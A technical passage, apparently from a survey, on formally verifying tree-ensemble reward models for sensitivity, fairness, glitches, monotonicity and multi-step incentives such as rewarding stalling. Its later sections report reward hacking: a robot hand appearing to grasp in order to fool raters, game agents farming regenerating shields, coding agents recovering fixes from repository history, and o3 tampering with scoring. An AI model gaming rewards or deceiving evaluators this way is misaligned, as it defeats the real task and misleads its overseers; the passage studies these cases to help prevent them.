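Suppose the training data for the running example contain no responses with h > 5 and r > 7. The second method could exclude that box, which contains every pair whose decision depends on length. The search would then find no counterexample, although the system still accepts long, high-risk responses. Excluding such inputs may be reasonable for a loan model whose applicants resemble past ones, but it is riskier for a reward model under optimisation pressure. A developer can run the proof over the full domain and use the restricted search to find examples worth adding to the training set.

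### Counting sensitive cells

A yes-or-no check gives the same answer for a model with one tiny sensitive region as for a model that is sensitive almost everywhere. XCount, a tool by Naik and colleagues, estimates how many regions are sensitive. It divides the input space into cells at all of the ensemble's thresholds, so the output is constant on each cell. A cell is sensitive if another cell differs from it only in the sensitive features, by at most d threshold crossings, and their outputs differ by more than G.

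The running example has 12 cells. With length as the sensitive feature, d = 1 and G = 1.5, the four cells with r > 7 are sensitive because crossing l = 6 changes their reward by 2. In the other eight, it changes the reward by only 1. Sensitivity depends on the size of this change, so a cell can be sensitive even if length never affects the decision. In two of the four sensitive cells, h is at most 5 and the system rejects the response at any length.

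XCount represents trees as algebraic decision diagrams, which are like binary decision diagrams but can end in any number, not just 0 or 1. One could add up the diagrams of all the trees, subtract a second copy in which the sensitive features have changed, and count the cells where the difference exceeds G, but the combined diagram soon becomes too large.

XCount therefore solves a separate problem for each pair of settings of the sensitive features. Fixing these settings makes many branches of the trees unreachable, which shrinks the diagrams. The same cell can be sensitive in several of these problems, so adding up the counts would give too high a total. XCount instead keeps a random sample of the sensitive cells found so far. Before adding cells from the next problem, it removes from the sample any that are also sensitive in that problem. When the sample grows too large, XCount discards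 about half of it at random and halves its sampling rate. At the end, it estimates the total by dividing the sample size by the sampling rate. For example, 500 cells at a rate of 1/1,024 give an estimate of 512,000.

Naik and colleagues state that the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. They set both ε and δ to 0.1. At these settings, the proof as printed holds only if the true count is at least about 1,640. With only a few dozen sensitive cells, random variation in the sample would often exceed 10%. In the experiments, 99% of the estimates that they could compare with an exact count were within 10% of it. Even so, an estimate of zero does not prove insensitivity; proving it still requires a tool such as SensPB or SViM.

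The comparison covered 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6. With 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem, XCount solved 1,552 problems, the general-purpose exact counter Ganak solved 721, and the single combined diagram solved 153. XCount finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds, so counting is feasible only for much smaller ensembles than the yes-or-no check.

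The counts can help a developer choose between equally accurate models. Naik and colleagues trained census income models with different amounts of L1 regularisation, a penalty that discourages complex trees. Stronger regularisation hardly changed predictive performance but tended to reduce the number of sensitive cells. They divided the input space at the combined thresholds of all the models, so that a model would not have more sensitive cells simply because it had more thresholds.

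### Measuring the share of inputs

A cell count gives a small region of the input space the same weight as a large one. BoxQTE, the tool from *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, instead measures the share of the input space, by volume, where the sensitive features cannot change the decision. In the running example, length can flip the decision only when both h is within a particular half of its range and r is within a particular three tenths of its range. That region is 15% of the domain, so the share is 85%.

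An SMT solver looks for pairs of boxes that receive different decisions, where changing an input's sensitive features can move it from one box to the other. For each pair, BoxQTE calculates which part of the first box can reach the second. It then combines these parts without counting any overlap twice. While it runs, it maintains lower and upper bounds on the fair share of the domain. If it has examined boxes covering 60% of the domain and found that 10% of the domain is unfair, the fair share must be between 50% and 90%.

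BoxQTE can also let the other features differ slightly, so that it compares people who are similar but not identical. Almost every classifier fails this version if it is applied without exceptions, because two similar inputs can always lie on opposite sides of a threshold. The tool therefore lets the user ignore inputs for which the model's confidence is below a chosen level.

The tests used boosted ensembles of 50 trees of depth 3, trained on five datasets common in fairness research. BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25 settings, in 131 seconds on average. A general method that repeatedly splits the input space finished five to nine of them within ten minutes, depending on how it chose its splits.

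Exact measurement can reveal exceptions that testing seldom finds. In a German credit model, age could change the decision for only 0.04% of inputs. BoxQTE measured this share in 27 seconds and could then draw almost a million different examples of such inputs. The best of four fairness-testing tools found 1,930 in an hour. BoxQTE treats every combination of feature values as equally likely, so the 0.04% figure does not measure the share of applicants affected.

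Even a share of 100% does not rule out indirect effects through related features. BoxQTE established in less than a tenth of a second that neither race nor gender could change any prediction of the census income model. But the census data also record family relationships, with values such as "husband" and "wife", so a model that ignores the gender feature can still treat men and women differently. Likewise, a reward model proven to ignore length can still reward verbosity through other features.

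### Glitches

Sensitivity checks do not cover how the output changes between the two inputs. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study outputs that change abruptly and then change back as one feature rises. A glitch consists of three inputs that differ only in that feature, where the output at the middle input is either higher than both outer outputs or lower than both. The glitch's magnitude is the smaller of the two changes in output, divided by the distance between the outer inputs.

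The running example has such a glitch in risk. For h = 8 and l = 9, the reward falls from 4 to 0 when r passes 4, then rises to 1 when r passes 7. The smaller of the two changes is 1 and the outer inputs are just over 3 apart, so the magnitude is about 0.33. If the second threshold were 4.1 instead of 7, the magnitude would be about 10. In both cases, the system accepts the response, then rejects it, then accepts it again as risk increases.

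The search uses three copies of the mixed-integer program, one for each input. Chandra and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for trees of depth 4. Their tool, Vikriti, searches for glitches that flip the decision, and it found some in all 15 models with reported results. For 14 of these models, it found a glitch with a magnitude above 0.001 in under eight minutes. Finding the largest glitch took longer, and for five models the search reached its 5,000-second limit.

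One glitch appeared in a model that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant. As the number of concave points on the cells' outlines increased, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose again within a tiny range. More concave points usually mean cancer is more likely, and three oncologists independently confirmed that the drop was an anomaly.

There is less evidence that glitches in general are mistakes. Chandra and colleagues searched near 2,200 test inputs for one IJCNN1 model and found 258 robustness violations and 34 glitches. At least 35 of the violations were to be expected, because nearby training examples also had different labels. Searching for glitches gives a developer fewer cases to review, but some glitches also matched patterns in the training data.

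A monotone constraint rules out every glitch in the constrained feature, but a developer cannot use one when the output should rise and then fall, as it might with length if responses can be both too short and too long. A limit on the magnitude can forbid a narrow spike, which has a large magnitude, and still allow a gradual rise and fall over the whole range of lengths, which has a small one.

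## Which alignment requirements on a reward can be proved exactly

A checker can determine exactly whether a reward model meets a requirement if the requirement is about the model's outputs over a set of inputs defined by boxes or linear constraints. "No response with a risk above 7 gets a reward above 0" has this form, but "the reward encourages honesty" does not. Several requirements that matter for alignment can be written this way, and checking most of them takes only one or two copies of the model.

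### Six queries

In the table, x and y are any two responses, while x and x′ differ only in the feature that the requirement concerns.

| Requirement | What the solver looks for | Copies | Answer for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest reward goes to an acceptable response | the x that maximises R(x) | 1 | holds: the maximum is 4, at r ≤ 4, h > 5, l > 6 |
| No response with r > 4 gets more than 0 | x with r > 4 and R(x) > 0 | 1 | fails: the reward reaches 1 |
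| Every acceptable response (r ≤ 4, h > 5) scores above every forbidden one (r > 7) | acceptable x and forbidden y with R(x) ≤ R(y) | 2, but separable | holds: at least 3 against at most 1 |
| More risk never raises the reward | x and x′ with r < r′ and R(x) < R(x′) | 2 | fails by up to 1 |
| Length has no effect | x and x′ with l ≠ l′ and R(x) ≠ R(x′) | 2 | fails by up to 2 |
| R and another model S rank all pairs alike | x and y with R(x) > R(y) and S(x) ≤ S(y), or the same with R and S exchanged | 2 of each model | depends on S |

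Real optimisers usually fall short of the maximum reward, so a developer may also want to know about responses that score close to it. The highest reward outside the acceptable region is 2, which proves that every response with a reward above 2 is acceptable. The reward is highest for long responses, so an optimised system will write at length whether or not the user benefits.

The third requirement compares two responses:

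for all x in A and y in F: R(x) > R(y)

Here A is the set of acceptable responses and F the set of forbidden ones. Nothing links x to y, so the requirement holds exactly when the worst acceptable response beats the best forbidden one:

min of R over A > max of R over F

These are two separate problems, each with one copy of the model. The minimum reward on r ≤ 4, h > 5 is 3, which occurs for short responses. The maximum reward on r > 7 is 1, which occurs for long and helpful responses. The ordering therefore holds with a margin of 2, even though the cap R ≤ 0 on r > 4 fails.

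A developer needs the cap if the system accepts every response with a positive reward. Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking, so the ordering guarantees that the system never returns a forbidden response when at least one of the N candidates is acceptable. Subtracting 1 from every reward would make the cap hold without changing any ranking, but a system that accepts only positive rewards would then reject some harmless responses, such as short ones with r ≤ 4 and h ≤ 5, whose reward would fall from 1 to 0.

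The ordering depends on how "acceptable" is defined. If every response with r ≤ 4 counts as acceptable, the minimum reward for an acceptable response drops to 1, the same as the reward of the best forbidden response. The dull but safe response h = 3, r = 2, l = 3 then gets the same reward as the risky response h = 8, r = 9, l = 9, so best-of-N sampling could return either.

Separating the two problems can also be too strict, because only responses to the same prompt compete with each other. If the model also used the prompt's difficulty as a feature, x and y would need equal difficulty, and the worst acceptable response and the best forbidden one might belong to different prompts. The separate minimum and maximum could still prove the requirement, but to refute it the checker would need both copies in one formula, as it does for monotonicity.

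In the last row, S is R*, the version of R corrected so that it never rises with risk. R* is the sum of T1 and a tree that adds 1 for long responses. It differs from R only for long responses with r > 7, where it is lower by 1. R and R* never rank a pair in opposite orders, but one can tie a pair that the other ranks. For example, with h = 8 and l = 9, R scores a risk of 9 above a risk of 6, while R* scores both 0. Because all the rewards are whole numbers, a reversal would require R − R* to differ by at least 2 between the two responses, and R − R* is always 0 or 1.

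The same calculation works for larger models. The difference between two tree ensembles is also a tree ensemble, made up of the trees from both models with the signs of one model's leaf values reversed. A checker can therefore use a single-input query to find the largest gap between two reward models.

### Total reward over a run

An agent that acts repeatedly maximises a total:

G = R(x₁) + R(x₂) + … + R(xₙ)

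A query about G needs one copy of the model for each time step, plus constraints that relate each state and action to the next state. The solver chooses the actions, rather than following a fixed policy as a closed-loop proof does, so it finds the best run that any policy could achieve.

Suppose a conversation has up to three turns and ends as soon as the assistant gives a response with h > 5, which solves the user's problem. R ranks single responses correctly. A low-risk response gets at least 3 if it solves the problem and at most 2 if it does not. But the highest total for a conversation is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, from two long, unhelpful responses followed by a helpful one, while solving the problem at once gets only 4. No check of single responses or pairs would reveal that R gives a higher total for stalling.

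Discounting, which multiplies the reward by a factor γ < 1 for each turn of delay, does not necessarily remove the incentive to stall. With γ = 0.9 and no limit on turns, stalling forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 under R, while solving the problem at once is worth 4. Suppose a second model gives the same rewards as R, except that low-risk helpful responses get 30 or 40 instead of 3 or 4. It ranks every pair of responses as R does, but solving the problem at once is now worth 40 and stalling forever is still worth 20. Two reward models can therefore rank all responses identically and still give a higher total reward to opposite behaviours.

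Skalse and colleagues proposed a definition in 2022 that covers such cases, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

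R and the second model are hackable in this sense, with "stall forever" as π and "solve at once" as π′. The definition is strict because one such pair of policies is enough, even if training would never produce either one.

The size of the formula grows with the length of the run. An ensemble of 100 trees over 50 steps becomes a formula with 5,000 trees. The rules of the environment must also be in a form the solver accepts. Multiplying the highest single reward by the number of steps is a quick alternative that gives a sound but loose bound. For the three-turn conversation, it gives 12 instead of 8.

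Random environments need a different method, because a solver that picks the next state freely would treat good luck as a choice. Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, bound the expected total exactly for a Markov chain, a system that moves between finitely many states with given probabilities. Trees or other models set the probabilities and rewards from a feature vector x, such as a patient's age and sex. If P is the matrix of probabilities and r the list of rewards, the list v of expected totals from each state satisfies

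v = γPv + r

The solver searches for the x that gives the highest or lowest total. Since P and v both depend on x, the equation multiplies unknowns, which makes the problem much harder than a linear program. Maaz and Chan first compute the range of each model's output and then use it to bound v before solving. For example, no total can exceed the highest single reward divided by 1 − γ. With trees of depth 8, these steps reduced the average time from 665 seconds to 1.7 seconds, and most of the gain came from the simple bound on v. The method assumes that x stays the same throughout the run and that the policy is already part of the chain, so it can check the total reward of a given policy but does not search for the best policy.

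### Value Alignment Verification

Sometimes the person checking an agent has a reward of their own in mind and wants to know whether the agent will act well by that standard. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out when a short test can prove this. They compare the test to a driving test that one could give to any agent. Let V*(s) be the highest expected discounted total, by the tester's reward R, that any policy can get from state s, and let V^π(s) be what the agent's policy π gets. The policy is ε-value aligned if

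V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

and exactly aligned if ε = 0.

The main theorem assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it acts optimally for some reward R′ of its own. It also assumes that R′ and the reward R that the agent is tested against are weighted sums of the same features, R(s) = w · φ(s) and R′(s) = w′ · φ(s). The tester can then verify exact alignment by asking for any one of four things: the weights w′, the reward R′ at sampled states, the agent's estimates of future reward, or its preferences between trajectories.

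To build the test, the tester first computes a policy that is optimal for R. For each state s and action a, let Φ(s, a) list the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes a and follows the tester's policy afterwards. Whenever a is optimal for the tester and b is not, the agent must satisfy

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

If all these inequalities hold, the tester's policy is also optimal for the agent under R′. Any action the tester considers suboptimal is strictly worse under R′, so a rational agent never takes it. The strict inequality also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make every policy optimal.

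The inequalities depend only on the tester's reward and the environment, so the same test works for every agent. With k features, k well-chosen samples of R′ suffice to recover the weights. In a small grid world with a goal, ordinary cells and water, two questions about preferred routes were enough. However, an aligned agent may fail the test if the tester is indifferent between two good actions and the agent strongly prefers one, even though the agent would behave perfectly.

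### When the theorem applies to a tree

A reward tree with fixed boxes is a weighted sum, with the leaf variables as features and the leaf values as weights, as in the mixed-integer program. The theorem therefore applies if the agent is rational and the tester's reward is constant on each of those boxes.

Take the stalling example again with T1 alone as the agent's reward, γ = 0.9 and only low-risk responses available. The agent gets 1 for stalling and 3 for solving the problem. The tester gives 0 for stalling and 3 for solving, so the tester's policy is to solve at once. Solving means one visit to the "solve" leaf. Stalling once means one visit to the "stall" leaf and then a visit to the "solve" leaf, discounted to 0.9. The difference gives a single inequality:

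0.1 × (value of solving) − (value of stalling) > 0

T1 fails because 0.3 − 1 is negative. In this case the agent really is misaligned, since it can earn 10 by stalling forever. If the "stall" leaf were worth 0.2 instead of 1, the agent would pass, and stalling forever would earn only 2.

Two trees learned from different comparisons generally have different boxes. A checker can cut the input space along the thresholds of both trees so that both rewards are constant on every piece, but the number of features may grow to the product of the trees' leaf counts. Bewley and colleagues regrow their reward tree from scratch after every round of comparisons, so a test built on one round's boxes might not fit the next round's. If the tester's reward changes continuously, as the true reward in the jet experiments does with distance, no finite set of boxes represents it exactly.

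A second result by Brown and colleagues covers such cases approximately and does not need shared features. If R and R′ differ by at most δ at every state, an agent that is optimal for R′ loses at most

2δ / (1 − γ)

by the tester's standard, in every environment with those states. For two tree ensembles, the largest-gap query gives δ exactly. R and R* differ by at most 1, so with γ = 0.9 the loss is at most 20. Adding 0.5 to R* at every step changes no optimal policy when runs never end, but it reduces the gap to 0.5 and the bound to 10. That is still a quarter of the highest possible total, 40. For long horizons, the two rewards have to be very close before this bound is useful.

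Rationality is the harder assumption to defend, because training rarely produces an optimal policy. Without that assumption, the tester has to examine the policy itself. Brown and colleagues proved that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment for a black-box policy, since a random policy might choose well every time by chance. A tree policy avoids this obstacle because a checker can read the action in every leaf. The tester's own standard can also be uncertain. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, some tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences, however, reached 72% accuracy.

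### Features that miss the point

A theorem about r is of little use if the risk rating is wrong, and the people whose judgements a reward is learned from can also be fooled. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Even if a reward tree learned from those judgements were monotone in "looks grasped", it would still reward the trick.

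A more recent failure involved a feature that nobody had thought of, the word "goblin", which became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and the pattern spread to responses without that personality.

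Indifference to creature words is a good requirement, but someone has to think of it, and the words have to be an input to the model. If the reward had been a tree over ratings for playfulness, accuracy and clarity, mentioning goblins would still have increased the reward whenever it raised the playfulness rating.

When a neural encoder computes the ratings, as in Li's reward model, a proof can still allow for a stated amount of error. Suppose each rating is off by at most 1. A response with a true risk above 7 then has a measured risk above 6, where R is still at most 1. But a response that is truly acceptable, with r ≤ 4 and h > 5, may be measured at r = 4.5 and h = 4.5, and its reward can be as low as −3, so the ordering no longer holds. Tightening "acceptable" to r ≤ 3 and h > 6 restores the ordering, because the measured values then stay within r ≤ 4 and h > 5, where R is at least 3.

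The difficulty is then to justify the assumption that the encoder's error never exceeds 1. Measuring its errors on a test set does not establish this bound, especially for text that an optimiser has chosen because it scores well.

### Rewards that worked as written

Even when its features are accurate and it is computed exactly as specified, a reward can produce the wrong behaviour. In a set of StarCraft II battles described by Dharna and colleagues, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, some of which regenerate. The agents learned to let these shields recover and then damage them again instead of finishing the enemy off. A monotonicity proof would have succeeded, because the reward rose with damage as intended. Finding the problem would have required a query over several time steps and a model of the game that included regeneration. Dharna and colleagues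 draw the same lesson from a boat-racing game, where an agent circled a lagoon to hit targets that kept reappearing and scored 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

Current coding agents find similar gaps. In a common training environment, the agent must fix a bug in a software project, and the reward is whether hidden tests pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) investigates agents that try to recover the original fix from the environment instead of working it out. This can work because developers usually build the environment by copying the project's full repository and resetting it to an earlier version, which can leave the fix in the repository's history. The recovered code is correct, so the tests pass and no property of the reward is violated. A model of the task that left out the repository's history would not contain the exploit.

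An agent may also interfere with the program that computes the reward, in which case a theorem about the intended function no longer applies to the reward actually computed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suggests that the difference may arise because the model could see the entire scoring function in the second set, though those tasks were also harder. If visibility is the cause, the main attraction of reward trees, that anyone can read them, could also make them easier to hack, although a developer can read a tree without showing it to the agent.

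Training can also transform a reward before it reaches the policy. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) builds a reward from checks on format, unit tests and final answers, and derives an ordering property for the total reward. According to the paper, this property does not guarantee the same ordering in the signal for individual tokens, because the training algorithm normalises rewards over parts of the response.

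### Finding specification errors before training

Despite these cases, many specification errors are visible in the reward itself, and a counterexample can reveal them before anyone trains a policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model trained on a reward that added points for behaviour to points for correct answers. By step 1,302, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. Changing the relative weights of the two kinds of points would have shifted the problem without fixing it, because the model could still earn behavioural points with wrong answers. The proposed repair awards behavioural points only when the answer is correct.

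A checker can state this repair as a requirement. Among incorrect answers, the behavioural features must have no effect:

for all x, x′ that are both incorrect and differ only in behavioural features: R(x) = R(x′)

Any reward that adds behavioural points separately fails the requirement immediately. The counterexample is a pair of wrong answers, one of which gets more points for its manner. As with the robot car's reward tree, someone still has to write down the requirement before training.

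When the environment is small enough to model completely, one can compute the best policy directly instead of using the list of requirements. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, does this for a grid with pits. Falling into a pit becomes optimal once the reward for it exceeds 7.774. With the reward set to 20, the exact calculation gave a policy that heads for the nearest pit, and the learning algorithm found the same policy in all ten runs. The researchers had earlier mistaken bad behaviour in another case for reward hacking, although it was not optimal for the reward as written. Comparing the learned policy with the exact optimum shows whether the reward or the training is at fault, which one cannot tell by watching the agent.

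Kumar recommends a loop for models that need to satisfy several rules: train, verify, use the counterexamples to choose a fix, and verify again. The second check matters because a model may still violate other rules after a fix makes it satisfy one, as happened with the monotone constraints in the earthquake study. Kumar also notes that such rules are necessary conditions, so a model that satisfies all of them can still be wrong in ways they don't cover. Similarly, an optimiser can exploit another flaw in a repaired reward. After the StarCraft researchers removed the incentive to farm shields, their agents found a way to break the simulator.
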